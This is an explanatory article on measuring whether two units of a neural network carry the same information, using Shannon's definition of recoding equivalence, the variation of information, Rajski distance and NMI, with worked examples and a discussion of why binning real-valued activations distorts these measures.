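# How to tell whether two units of a neural network encode the same information

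## What "the same information" means for two units

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. A unit is any piece of these activations that researchers examine to understand how a trained network works. It can be a single neuron, a whole layer, a subspace of a layer, the output of an attention head, or a feature that an auxiliary model has learned to extract from the activations. An attention head is the part of a transformer language model that carries information from one position in a text to another.

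Two units can carry the same information even when their outputs differ. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on French text and 0 on everything else, while another outputs 0 on French text and 5 on everything else. Their values never match, but each can be computed from the other, so each is a recoding of the other. This is easy to see with two neurons that each take two values. With thousands of units, each with its own range of values, researchers need a definition of "the same information" and a way to test for it.

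One reason to want such a test is to detect duplicate features in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each vector of activations as a sum of a few of them. Its dictionary can hold the same feature more than once. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to report a dictionary's duplication rate next to its reconstruction error. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts dictionary entries as duplicates when their directions in activation space nearly coincide. This criterion catches the most obvious duplicates, but it misses two entries with different directions whose activations always determine each other.

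Comparisons between trained models raise the same issue. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur, although broad clusters of meaning are more stable. How serious this is depends on what counts as recurring, because researchers who search only for a feature's old direction would count it as lost if the retrained autoencoder encoded it differently.

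A unit that seems to take over when others are removed need not have held a copy of their information. GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and a few attention heads do most of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports measurements of a known backup head. In the intact model, this head already attends strongly to the right name but adds only 0.07 to its margin over the wrong one. Removing the main heads raised the backup's contribution to 0.21. This increase could mean that the backup held a copy of the information all along, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests another possible explanation. On the same task, the seven heads that fit the paper's quantitative law all oppose other heads even in the intact model.

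### From activations to random variables

Without deliberately added noise, each unit in a trained network takes the same value every time the network runs on the same input. The randomness that information theory requires therefore has to come from the inputs. If we fix a distribution over inputs, such as passages drawn at random from a large corpus, each unit's activation becomes a random variable. We sample it by drawing an input, running the network, and reading off the unit's value.

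Any claim that two units encode the same information is relative to a distribution of inputs. Suppose one neuron responds to French and another responds to legal prose. On a corpus where all the French is legal prose and all the legal prose is French, the two carry the same information. If one French novel is added to the corpus, they no longer do, even though the network hasn't changed.

For now, we assume that each unit has only finitely many values, because the decimal values of real activations cause separate problems. A unit with finitely many values sorts the inputs into groups, one for each value. *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (2024) therefore treats it as a hard clustering of the data, meaning that each input belongs to exactly one group.

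### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Write p(x) for the probability that a unit X takes the value x. The entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A unit that takes four values equally often has an entropy of 2 bits; a neuron that fires on one input in eight, always at the same strength, has only 0.54.

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify X once Y is known. If X takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often and Y indicates only whether X is odd or even, then knowing Y leaves two equally likely values for X, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit.

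Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the odd-or-even example, the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. These measures are standard in the study of networks, but Barez and colleagues give the usual warning that they do not directly establish causal mechanisms. For example, two units may carry the same information even though the network uses only one of the units.

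### The same amount is not the same information

Two units can carry the same amount of information without sharing any. If two fair coins are tossed independently and each unit records one of the tosses, each unit has an entropy of 1 bit. Their mutual information is 0, so knowing one toss doesn't help predict the other.

Two units in a network can have the same entropy but encode different information. One neuron might fire on half of all inputs because half are in French, and another might fire on half because half have an even number of words. Comparing entropies would group these neurons together, because entropy measures only how finely a unit distinguishes inputs. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out that information theory is not concerned with what the information is about.

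In a note published in 1953, five years after he founded information theory, Claude Shannon observed that two entirely different sources might have the same entropy, but "certainly they are not producing the same information". Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022) quote this remark in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* and take it as the starting point for a theory of information itself, as distinct from its quantity.

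### Shannon's definition

The note is Shannon (1953), *The lattice theory of information*, and it runs to three pages. Its subject was communication systems in which several sources operate at once, such as a channel with a feedback path from receiver to transmitter. Shannon's idea was that any reversible encoding of a source carries the same information as the source, so the information should be whatever all these encodings have in common. The definition, in the modern form that *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) gives it, is this. X and Y are equivalent when there are two functions f and g such that

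Y = f(X) and X = g(Y)

with probability one. The information in X is the class of all variables equivalent to X.

Hunt and colleagues give an example from programming. One program returns 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. A second returns the word "Even" or "Odd". The outputs have different types, but both programs reveal the same fact about their input, and either output can easily be translated into the other.

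The definition requires two functions, f and g, such that Y = f(X) and X = g(Y). This is equivalent to a single one-to-one matching between the values of X and Y that occur with non-zero probability.

1. If x is such a value of X, then substituting one equation into the other gives g(f(x)) = x.
2. So f cannot send two different values of X to one value of Y. If f(x) = f(x′), applying g to both sides gives x = x′.
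3. Nor can f miss a value of Y. If y occurs, then y = f(g(y)), which makes y the image of g(y), a value that X takes.

So f is a bijection between the values X takes and the values Y takes. Conversely, if Y = h(X) for a bijection h, then f = h and g = h⁻¹ satisfy the definition.

A table of joint probabilities shows whether the units are equivalent. It has a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y, leaving out values that never occur. The units are equivalent exactly when every row and every column has a single non-zero entry.

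The restriction to values that occur matters for networks because many neurons pass their input through a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A rectifier is not invertible on all numbers, since −1 and −2 both become 0. But if the incoming number is never negative on a given set of inputs, the rectifier changes nothing on that set, and the values before and after it are equivalent.

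Equivalence in this sense is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides units into classes. If A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, there is no need to compare A with C. Equivalent units also have equal entropy, because if Y is a function of X then H(Y) ≤ H(X), and if X is also a function of Y then H(X) ≤ H(Y). Similar arguments show that equivalent units have the same conditional entropy given a third unit and the same mutual information with it.

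Other writers have used different names for this relation, in which each unit is a function of the other on the inputs considered. *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) uses "informationally equivalent". Crutchfield's *Information and Its Metric* (1990) uses "recoding-equivalent", which is the plainest name, and defines the information that a source produces as the class of sources recoding-equivalent to it. In his account, entropy is one of a family of measures of the size, or "volume", of such a class, so two independent coin tosses belong to different classes of the same size.

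### When only one direction holds

Often Y is a function of X but X is not a function of Y. For example, if X distinguishes French, Spanish and everything else, and Y only distinguishes French from the rest, then Y can be computed from X but not the reverse. Shannon's definition includes an order for these cases, in which X ≥ Y when Y = f(X) with probability one. X and Y are equivalent when X ≥ Y and Y ≥ X.

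The order is only partial, because for many pairs it holds in neither direction. Hunt and colleagues give an example with four colours: red, orange, green and blue. One function tests whether a colour is primary, which here means red or blue. Another tests whether it is a traffic-light colour, which excludes only blue. A third names the colour if it is primary and otherwise returns "not a primary colour". It helps to write each function as the groups it makes of the four inputs:

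| Function | Groups of inputs | Entropy if the colours are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Is it primary? | {red, blue}, {orange, green} | 1 bit |
| Is it a traffic-light colour? | {red, orange, green}, {blue} | 0.81 bits |
| Which primary colour, if any? | {red}, {blue}, {orange, green} | 1.5 bits |

Neither of the first two functions determines the other, although they share about 0.31 bits. The third determines both and contains exactly the information that the two give together. Each of its groups lies inside a single group of each of the first two. This is how the order is defined in general, with X ≥ Y when the groups of X subdivide those of Y. Two units are equivalent when their groups are identical, even if the groups have different labels. Any two units also have a greatest lower bound in this order, which is their common information, and Shannon called the resulting structure a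 lattice.

Conditional entropy makes the order measurable. H(Y|X) is zero exactly when each value of X leaves only one possible value of Y, which means Y is a function of X. Two units are therefore recoding-equivalent exactly when H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) are both zero, and their sum serves as a distance between units.

If one unit is known to determine the other, equal entropies prove that the two are equivalent, though equal entropies alone do not. The joint entropy of units X and Y equals both H(X) + H(Y|X) and H(Y) + H(X|Y). If Y is a function of X, then H(Y|X) is zero, and if H(X) also equals H(Y), then H(X|Y) must be zero too. This can save work in a network, because a layer that takes its input only from the previous layer is a function of that layer by construction.

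### A relabelling that correlation misses

Let a unit X take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and let a second unit Y relabel them:

| X | Y | X minus its mean | Y minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Both units have a mean of 1.5. The products in the last column add up to 0, so the covariance and correlation are both 0. The best straight-line prediction of Y from X is the constant 1.5, which explains none of the variance in Y. A researcher who screened pairs of units by correlation would classify this pair as unrelated.

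But the first two columns show that each value of X goes with exactly one value of Y, and vice versa. Both conditional entropies are therefore 0, and the mutual information is 2 bits, the full entropy of each unit. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so although independent units always have zero correlation, dependent units can have it too. Mutual information is zero only if the units are independent.

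This example was chosen because its correlation is exactly 0. Of the 24 possible relabellings of four values, the only other one with zero correlation is its mirror image, which sends 0, 1, 2, 3 to 2, 0, 3, 1. The remaining 22 give correlations ranging from −1 to 1, but all 24 give a mutual information of 2 bits.

Shannon's definition allows f and g to be any functions, so two units can count as equivalent even though the network may not be able to use the equivalence. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs cannot recover X from Y by scaling Y. It would need something closer to a lookup table. Hunt and colleagues object to the definition with a more extreme example, a program that returns 1 on even numbers and runs forever on odd ones. Formally it draws the same distinction as the program that returns 1 or 0, but someone waiting for an answer about an odd number never gets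 one, and only an uncomputable function could translate the first program's behaviour into the second's.

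## Computing the distance between units with few states

For two units with finitely many values, the sum of the two conditional entropies,

D(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X),

is the information distance between the units. It adds the bits still missing about X when Y is known to the bits still missing about Y when X is known. So it gives more than a yes or no: for a pair that isn't equivalent, it tells us how far from equivalent the pair is.

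### From counts to bits

Computing D takes only a table of counts.

1. Run the network on N inputs and record the pair of values (x, y) for each one.
2. Count how often each pair occurs and divide by N, which gives p(x,y). The row and column totals give p(x) and p(y).
3. Compute H(X), H(Y) and the joint entropy H(X,Y), which is the usual entropy formula applied to the cells of the table. Empty cells add nothing.
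4. Combine them: D(X,Y) = 2H(X,Y) − H(X) − H(Y).

Step 4 works because the joint entropy equals H(Y) + H(X|Y), so H(X|Y) is H(X,Y) − H(Y), and H(Y|X) is likewise H(X,Y) − H(X). Since I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), the same distance has two other common forms:

D(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − 2I(X;Y) = H(X,Y) − I(X;Y).

As an example, let X be a neuron that fires on half of all inputs, and let Y be a copy of X with 10% of its values flipped at random. On 1,000 inputs the counts might be:

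| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 450 | 50 |
| X = 1 | 50 | 450 |

Each unit has an entropy of 1 bit. The joint entropy is 1.47 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits and the distance is 2 × 1.47 − 2 = 0.94 bits. The two units agree on 90% of inputs but share only about half a bit of information, because random guessing would give 50% agreement.

*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) applies the same method to real networks. It sorts each neuron's activations into bins, then computes the entropy of every neuron and the mutual information of every pair. The distance can be calculated from these by subtraction. The choice of bins matters a great deal, except for units that really have few states, which don't need binning.

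### Zero distance means equivalence

The distance D is zero only for recoding-equivalent units. Neither of its two terms can be negative, so if D = 0, both are zero. The term H(X|Y) is the average, over the values y that occur, of the entropy of X when Y = y. These entropies can't be negative either, so if their average is zero, each y leaves exactly one possible x. X is therefore a function of Y, and by the same argument Y is a function of X.

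A researcher can find which units are exactly equivalent on a sample without building the pairwise tables. They go through the inputs in a fixed order and number each unit's values by first appearance, so the first value becomes 1, the next new value becomes 2, and so on. Two units are equivalent on the sample exactly when their numbered sequences match, so sorting the sequences once finds every group of equivalent units. The distance is still needed to find pairs that nearly match.

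### The triangle inequality

For any three units,

D(X,Z) ≤ D(X,Y) + D(Y,Z).

The proof starts with one direction of the distance:

H(X|Z) ≤ H(X,Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(X|Y,Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(X|Y).

The first step holds because describing X and Y together takes at least as many bits as describing X alone. The equality splits that description into two stages, Y and then X. The last step holds because knowing Z as well as Y can't increase the uncertainty about X. Swapping X and Z gives H(Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X) + H(Z|Y), and adding the two inequalities gives the triangle inequality for D. Because D also has symmetry and the zero property, it is a metric on classes of equivalent units.

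Exact equivalence is transitive. For approximate equivalence, the triangle inequality gives a weaker guarantee that the distance between two units is at most the sum of the distances along any chain connecting them. Suppose a researcher takes ten successive snapshots of one neuron during training, and each is within 0.02 bits of the one before. The first and last snapshots are then at most 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 bits apart, and the researcher can establish this without comparing them directly.

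A bound in bits also limits how often a translation goes wrong. Suppose someone guesses X from Y by always choosing the likeliest value. If that value has probability p when Y = y, then the entropy of X given y is at least −log₂ p, which is at least (1 − p)/ln 2. Averaging over y gives

probability of a wrong guess ≤ 0.69 × H(X|Y).

Across the nine links above, the best prediction of the first snapshot from the last is therefore wrong on at most 12.5% of inputs. This bound is usually loose. For the flipped neuron, the bound is 32%, while the true error rate is 10%.

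Conclusions about one unit also carry over to its near-equivalents. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* proves that two units' entropies differ by at most D(X,Y). This allows a quick screen, since units whose entropies differ by 0.5 bits must be at least 0.5 bits apart. A similar bound holds for the information the units carry about a third variable W, such as the language of the text. I(X;W) is at most I(Y;W) + H(X|Y), because any information about W that X adds to Y must come from the part of X that Y does not determine.

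Mutual information alone does not allow such chaining. If b1 and b2 are independent fair bits, the pair (b1,b2) shares 1 bit of information with each, but b1 and b2 share none with each other.

*An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* proves that the two sides of the triangle inequality D(s,c) ≤ D(s,x) + D(x,c) are equal exactly when s and c together determine x and are independent once x is known. Even then, s and c may share information. *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2020) aims to split the information in a sentence x into a style part s and a content part c. It bases its training objective on D(s,x) + D(x,c) − D(s,c) and states that this expression reaches zero only if the two parts are independent. A counterexample uses a third fair bit, b3. Let x be (b1,b2,b3), s be (b1,b2)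 and c be (b1,b3). The distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the expression is zero, although both parts contain b1.

### Shannon, Rajski, Crutchfield and Meilă

Several people arrived at this distance in different ways. Shannon noted in his 1953 paper that the sum of the two conditional entropies is a distance on his lattice. Czesław Rajski turned it into a ratio by dividing by the joint entropy, and he discussed the "normed information rate" of discrete variables in *O unormowanym ilorazie informacji dyskretnych zmiennych losowych*, a paper from the early 1960s. In 1990, Crutchfield derived a distance between information sources from an algebra of measurements and applied it to quantum uncertainty and dynamical systems.

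The name "variation of information" comes from statistics. Marina Meilă proposed the measure in 2003, in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, as the information lost and gained in changing from one clustering of a data set to another. She found that it is a metric. Two years later, in *Comparing Clusterings*, Meilă (2005) thanked a reviewer for pointing her to Rajski's work. Her results apply to units with finitely many values because each such unit defines a clustering of the inputs.

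The 2005 paper also explains why this formula deserves preference over others that are zero for identical clusterings. Meilă listed properties that a sensible distance might have, which for units come to the following:

- **Symmetry.** The order of the two units doesn't matter.
- **Additivity under refinement.** Take a constant unit, any unit X, and a unit that separates every input from every other. The distance from the constant unit to X, plus the distance from X to the finest unit, equals the distance from one extreme to the other.
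- **Additivity through the pair.** The distance from X to Y equals the distance from X to the joint unit (X,Y) plus the distance from (X,Y) to Y.
- **Convex additivity.** If Y subdivides the groups of X, then D(X,Y) is the average, weighted by group size, of the distances that the subdivisions create inside each group.
- **Scale.** A unit with K equally common values is at distance log K from a constant unit.

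Only the information distance has all five properties. Meilă showed that the other properties force the logarithm in the last item. If the distance from a constant unit to K equal groups is some non-decreasing function h(K), they imply h(KM) = h(K) + h(M), and only multiples of the logarithm satisfy that. The multiple sets the unit of measurement, such as bits.

Since log K has no upper limit, no distance that stays between 0 and 1 can keep all the other properties.

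### Two ratios: the Rajski distance and NMI

The Rajski distance divides the information distance by the joint entropy:

d(X,Y) = D(X,Y) / H(X,Y) = 1 − I(X;Y) / H(X,Y).

The distance d is 0 by convention when both units are constant. Otherwise, it is 0 exactly when the units are equivalent and 1 exactly when they are independent. If we picture the two units as overlapping regions whose areas are their entropies, d is the share of the total area outside the overlap.

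It is also a metric, even though dividing a metric by a quantity that varies from pair to pair can break the triangle inequality. Horibe's proof again handles one direction at a time. Let a = H(X|Y) and b = H(Y|Z).

1. H(X,Y) is a + H(Y), and H(Y) is at most H(Y,Z) = b + H(Z). So a/H(X,Y) ≥ a/(a + b + H(Z)).
2. H(Y,Z) is b + H(Z), so b/H(Y,Z) ≥ b/(a + b + H(Z)).
3. Added together, the two left-hand sides are at least (a + b)/(a + b + H(Z)).
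4. The earlier proof showed that a + b ≥ H(X|Z). A fraction of the form t/(t + c) grows with t, so the sum is at least H(X|Z)/(H(X|Z) + H(Z)), which equals H(X|Z)/H(X,Z).

Swapping X and Z and adding the two results gives d(X,Z) ≤ d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z). Chaining works as before, though a bound above 1 is uninformative.

Normalized mutual information, or NMI, is a similarity, so higher means closer. Several versions exist, and the one used here divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies:

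NMI(X,Y) = I(X;Y) / √(H(X)H(Y)).

*Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) used this version to compare the hidden neurons of a network trained on a physics problem with the variables physicists had devised for the same problem. NMI is 0 for independent units and 1 for equivalent ones. Only equivalent units reach 1, because mutual information is at most the smaller of the two entropies, and the geometric mean of the entropies is at least that large. This definition is for units whose values are fixed by the input. Noisy units need an adjusted definition, and *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* treats them with both NMI and VI.

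1 − NMI is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. The pair (b1,b2) has an NMI of 0.71 with b1 and with b2, so it is at distance 0.29 from each. But b1 and b2 are independent, so the distance between them is 1, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. D and the Rajski distance satisfy the triangle inequality, so researchers can use either one to bound the distance between two units from their distances to a third. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) covers the metric properties of a wider range of such measures, and corrections for chance agreement in finite samples.

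### Three fair bits

Three independent fair coin tosses b1, b2 and b3 are enough to show how the measures differ. Entropies and distances are in bits.

| X | Y | H(X\|Y) | H(Y\|X) | I | D | Rajski | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b1,b2) | (b1, whether b1 = b2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (b1,b2) | (b1,b3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| (b1,b2) | b1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| (b1,b2,b3) | b1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
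| b1 | b2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b1 | b1, flipped 10% of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

In the top row, Y is a relabelling of X. Anyone who knows b1 and whether b2 matches it can work out b2, so the distance is 0.

For (b1,b2) and (b1,b3), the joint unit contains all three bits, so H(X,Y) is 3. The units share one bit, so D = 3 − 1 = 2 and the Rajski distance is 2/3.

Three pairs in the table have D = 2, although their units are related in different ways. In one pair the units are independent, in another they share half of each unit's information, and in the third one unit, b1, is contained in the other, (b1,b2,b3). The Rajski distance distinguishes the independent pair from the other two but is the same for those two.

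The ratios can also rank pairs in opposite orders. By NMI, b1 is closer to (b1,b2,b3) than to its own noisy copy (0.58 against 0.53). By Rajski distance, the noisy copy is slightly closer (0.64 against 0.67), and by D it is much closer. NMI penalizes containment less than Rajski distance does, because when Y is a function of X, NMI equals the square root of H(Y)/H(X), while one minus the Rajski distance equals H(Y)/H(X).

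### When each measure misleads

D is an absolute amount, so it tends to grow with the size of the units. Two ten-bit units that share nine bits are at distance 2, the same as two unrelated coin tosses. Their Rajski distance is 2/11, or 0.18, which better reflects how much they share. On a fixed set of n equally weighted inputs, D can't exceed log₂ n, or about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs. *Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007), which compares ways of dividing a network's nodes into communities, therefore divides the distance by log n. This helps when comparing data sets of different sizes, but within one data set every distance is divided by the same number, so larger units still tend to be further apart.

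Two units with low entropy can be a small distance apart even if they are unrelated. Suppose two independent neurons each fire on one input in a thousand. Each has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so the distance D between them is only 0.023 bits. A researcher who treated every pair within 0.05 bits as near-equivalent would include these two, even though they share no information. Any threshold on D therefore has to be small compared with the units' entropies.

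The ratios avoid that mistake but become unstable when entropy is small. Suppose two neurons fire on the same ten inputs in a sample of 10,000. Their Rajski distance is 0. If the second neuron misses one of the ten, the Rajski distance rises to 0.16. For two neurons that fire on the same 5,000 inputs, one miss raises it only to 0.003. The distances in bits after these misses are about the same, 0.002 and 0.003. The problem is worse for a neuron that never fires, because NMI becomes zero divided by zero.

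Meilă points out another drawback of bounded distances. Using a scale from 0 to 1 means assuming that clusterings become only negligibly more diverse as the number of clusters grows. The Rajski distance from a constant unit to either b1 or (b1,b2,b3) is 1, even though three times as much information separates the second pair. A researcher who compares units of very different sizes should therefore report D, the Rajski distance and the units' entropies together.

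### Reading a small non-zero distance

The two conditional entropies can distinguish a noisy copy of a unit from a coarser version of it, which their sum D can't do alone. In the table, D is 2 bits both for (b1,b2) against (b1,b3) and for (b1,b2,b3) against b1. In the first pair, each conditional entropy is 1 bit, because each unit encodes one bit that the other doesn't. In the second pair, they are 2 bits and 0. Since H(Y|X) is zero, b1 is a function of the larger unit. Researchers should report both conditional entropies. According to RDocumentation, the R function vi.dist can return them along with their sum.

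The split between H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) matters just as much when their total is small. Take again the unit X that distinguishes French, Spanish and everything else, and the unit Y that only separates French from the rest. If 20% of a corpus is French and 1% is Spanish, then H(Y|X) is 0 and H(X|Y) is 0.078 bits. A fair bit and a copy of it that is flipped on one input in 240 are also 0.078 bits apart, but with 0.039 bits in each direction. The flipped copy makes rare, scattered errors, whereas replacing X with Y would preserve the ability to detect French but completely remove the ability to detect Spanish.

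When both conditional entropies are clearly above zero, neither unit's state determines the other's. The units may still share some information that either one determines exactly, called their common information, or they may be related only statistically.

The table of counts also shows which values of Y account for the missing bits. H(X|Y) is a sum with one term for each value of Y, equal to p(y) times the entropy of X given that value. In the language example, the term for "French" is zero, and the term for "not French" is the full 0.078 bits. Reading the inputs in the smaller cells of that column would reveal the Spanish texts. For the flipped bit, the two terms are equal, and the inputs in the off-diagonal cells have nothing in common.

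## Why real-valued activations defeat the exact test

The tables of counts in the previous section work only if values repeat, and real activations rarely do. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, and a neuron that responds at all to two different passages will usually produce two different numbers, even if they differ only in the sixth decimal place. An exact test treats that small difference the same way as the difference in activation between a French passage and a Spanish one.

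### With distinct values, every pair is at distance zero

Suppose a researcher runs a network on N inputs and unit X takes a different value on each of them. Each value then has probability 1/N, so H(X) = log₂ N. The same goes for a second unit Y. No pair of values repeats either, so H(X,Y) is also log₂ N, and

D(X,Y) = 2 log₂ N − log₂ N − log₂ N = 0.

With 10,000 inputs, each unit has 13.3 bits of entropy and seems to share all of it with the other, which makes the Rajski distance 0 and the NMI 1. The calculation doesn't depend on how X and Y are related, so two columns of random numbers would give the same result.

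On these 10,000 inputs, each unit really is a function of the other, so the distance of zero is correct. But the function is a lookup table with 10,000 rows, and it can't predict one unit's activation from the other's on a new input. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the table grows with the sample and the distance stays at zero.

Rectified neurons have this problem to a lesser degree because their zeros repeat. If two independent neurons are each zero on half of 10,000 inputs and take distinct values on the rest, each has an entropy of 7.1 bits. Both are zero on about 2,500 inputs, so their joint entropy is 10.5 bits and they seem to share 3.8 bits. Their Rajski distance is 0.63, but it should be 1 because they are independent.

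Real-valued activations almost always defeat the exact test for whole layers. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) explain in *Information Bottleneck* that a network with random initial weights and invertible activation functions gives different activations to any two different inputs with probability one. Every layer then has the maximum entropy, the logarithm of the size of the data set. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018) measured a small network at full machine precision on 4,096 inputs, and most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) throughout training.

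Rounding the activations may not be enough. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examined a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, recording only whether each neuron's activation was above zero. On 10,000 images, the entropy of a layer was still about 9.21 nats. This is ln 10,000, the value reached when every image produces a different pattern of activations above and below zero. One layer of this network has 128 neurons, which allows 2¹²⁸ patterns, and even 14 neurons would allow more patterns than there were images.

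### For continuous variables, mutual information is infinite

One might hope to avoid the problem by treating activations as continuous variables and replacing the sums with integrals. The entropy formula then becomes the differential entropy,

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx,

where p is now a probability density. For a unit spread evenly over an interval of width w, this is log₂ w. A unit that is uniform on [0,1] has a differential entropy of 0 bits. Multiply its values by 8 and it has 3 bits; divide them by 8 and it has −3. In general, a smooth invertible function f changes the entropy by the average logarithm of its slope:

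h(f(X)) = h(X) + E[log₂ |f′(X)|].

Two recoding-equivalent units can therefore differ in differential entropy, so this quantity can't be a property of the information in Shannon's sense.

Mutual information does not change under smooth invertible recodings, which Goldfeld and colleagues list among its advantages. But it is infinite in just the cases that matter here. Let X be uniform on [0,1] and let Y be an invertible function of X. If [0,1] is divided into m equal intervals, Y determines which one X falls in, so I(X;Y) is at least log₂ m. This holds for every m, so I(X;Y) is infinite.

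*The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) proves that if Y = T(X) for any measurable function T, invertible or not, and Y has some continuous range of values, then I(X;Y) is infinite. The proof compares the actual joint distribution of the two units with the one they would have if they were independent.

1. The pairs (x, T(x)) lie on the graph of T, and the actual distribution gives this graph positive probability over the continuous range of Y.
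2. If Y were independent of X, it would have to hit the exact value T(x) by luck. No single value in the continuous range has positive probability, so the chance of this is zero.
3. Mutual information is infinite whenever the actual distribution gives positive probability to something that independence rules out.

Infinite mutual information doesn't show whether one unit recodes the other or loses some of its information. Let X be uniform on [−1,1] and let Y = |X|. Y loses the sign of X, so the two are not equivalent, yet I(X;Y) is infinite. The distance D = H(X) + H(Y) − 2I(X;Y) is then undefined, because it subtracts infinity from infinity.

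Shannon's definition still makes sense for such units, since it requires only that the functions f and g exist. But researchers can no longer check whether they exist by measuring entropies.

### The dispute over compression

Both failures came up in an argument about the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs. Its neurons used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins and estimated how much information each layer carried about the input. Each layer is a function of the input, so the estimate is the entropy of the binned layer. This estimate rose early in training and then fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the fall compression and proposed that it explains why deep networks do well on new data.

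Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with rectified neurons and 100 bins, and found no compression in the rectified layers. They used a model with a single tanh neuron and a Gaussian input to trace the difference to the combination of tanh and binning. As the neuron's weight grew, the binned information first rose and then fell towards 1 bit, because nearly all activations landed in the two outermost bins. The neuron was invertible at every non-zero weight, so its actual mutual information with the input was infinite. When they spaced the bins evenly in the neurons' inputs instead of their outputs, compression disappeared from most layers of the original tanh network.

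Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review site that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and showed a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. By 2020, studies disagreed. Of the 21 that Lorenzen and colleagues list from a review by Geiger, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

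Goldfeld and colleagues explained that the published curves had tracked clustering, as the network moved inputs of the same class closer together. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between input and layer is either infinite or constant, so the curves could not show it changing. They showed clustering because the entropy of a binned layer falls as activations gather in fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this in networks with noise added to every neuron, where mutual information is finite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that this noise is part of how such a network runs, whereas earlier studies had used bins or noise only to take the measurement.

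The results did not fully support either side. A linear network compressed without any saturating neurons, which is evidence against the view that saturation is the sole cause. A tanh network trained with a method that constrained its weights hardly compressed at all, and it did better on test data than the one that compressed.

Later writers mostly accept the point about measurement. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that the values computed by binning differ from the true ones, which are infinite. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which favors the theory, also reports that bin size strongly affects the result.

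The dispute shows that a distance between two units computed from bins depends on geometry as well as information. It also shows that successive layers can't be compared by their entropies alone, because a binned layer is not a function of the binned layer before it. Two inputs that share a bin in one layer can fall into different bins in the next. Information about the input can then seem to increase from one layer to the next, which Saxe and colleagues identify as an artifact of binning the activations only for analysis, while the network itself runs on unbinned values.

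### Equal-width bins

To get a finite and informative distance, a researcher has to choose a resolution, the smallest difference in activation that counts. Equal-width bins, the most common choice, give each unit finitely many values but can make equivalent units look different.

Let X be uniform on [0,1] and let Y be X cubed. Each is a continuous function of the other, so the right distance is 0. Entropies and distances in bits are:

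| Bins per unit | H(X) | H(Y) | I | D | Rajski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of equal width | 2 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.66 |
| 8 of equal width | 3 | 2.35 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 0.47 |
| 4 quantile bins | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With four equal-width bins, 63% of the values of Y fall in the lowest bin. That bin covers the first two bins of X and about half of the third, so Y's bin is often little help in predicting X's. The Rajski distance is 0.66, about the same as for two units that each encode two bits and have one in common.

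Finer bins do not solve this. Where the cube stretches or squeezes the scale, one bin of one unit spans several bins of the other, however narrow the bins are. With unlimited data, D settles above 2 bits as the bins get narrower. The Rajski distance falls towards 0, but only because the joint entropy keeps growing. With a limited sample, very fine bins bring back the first problem, because each input gets its own bin and all distances go to zero.

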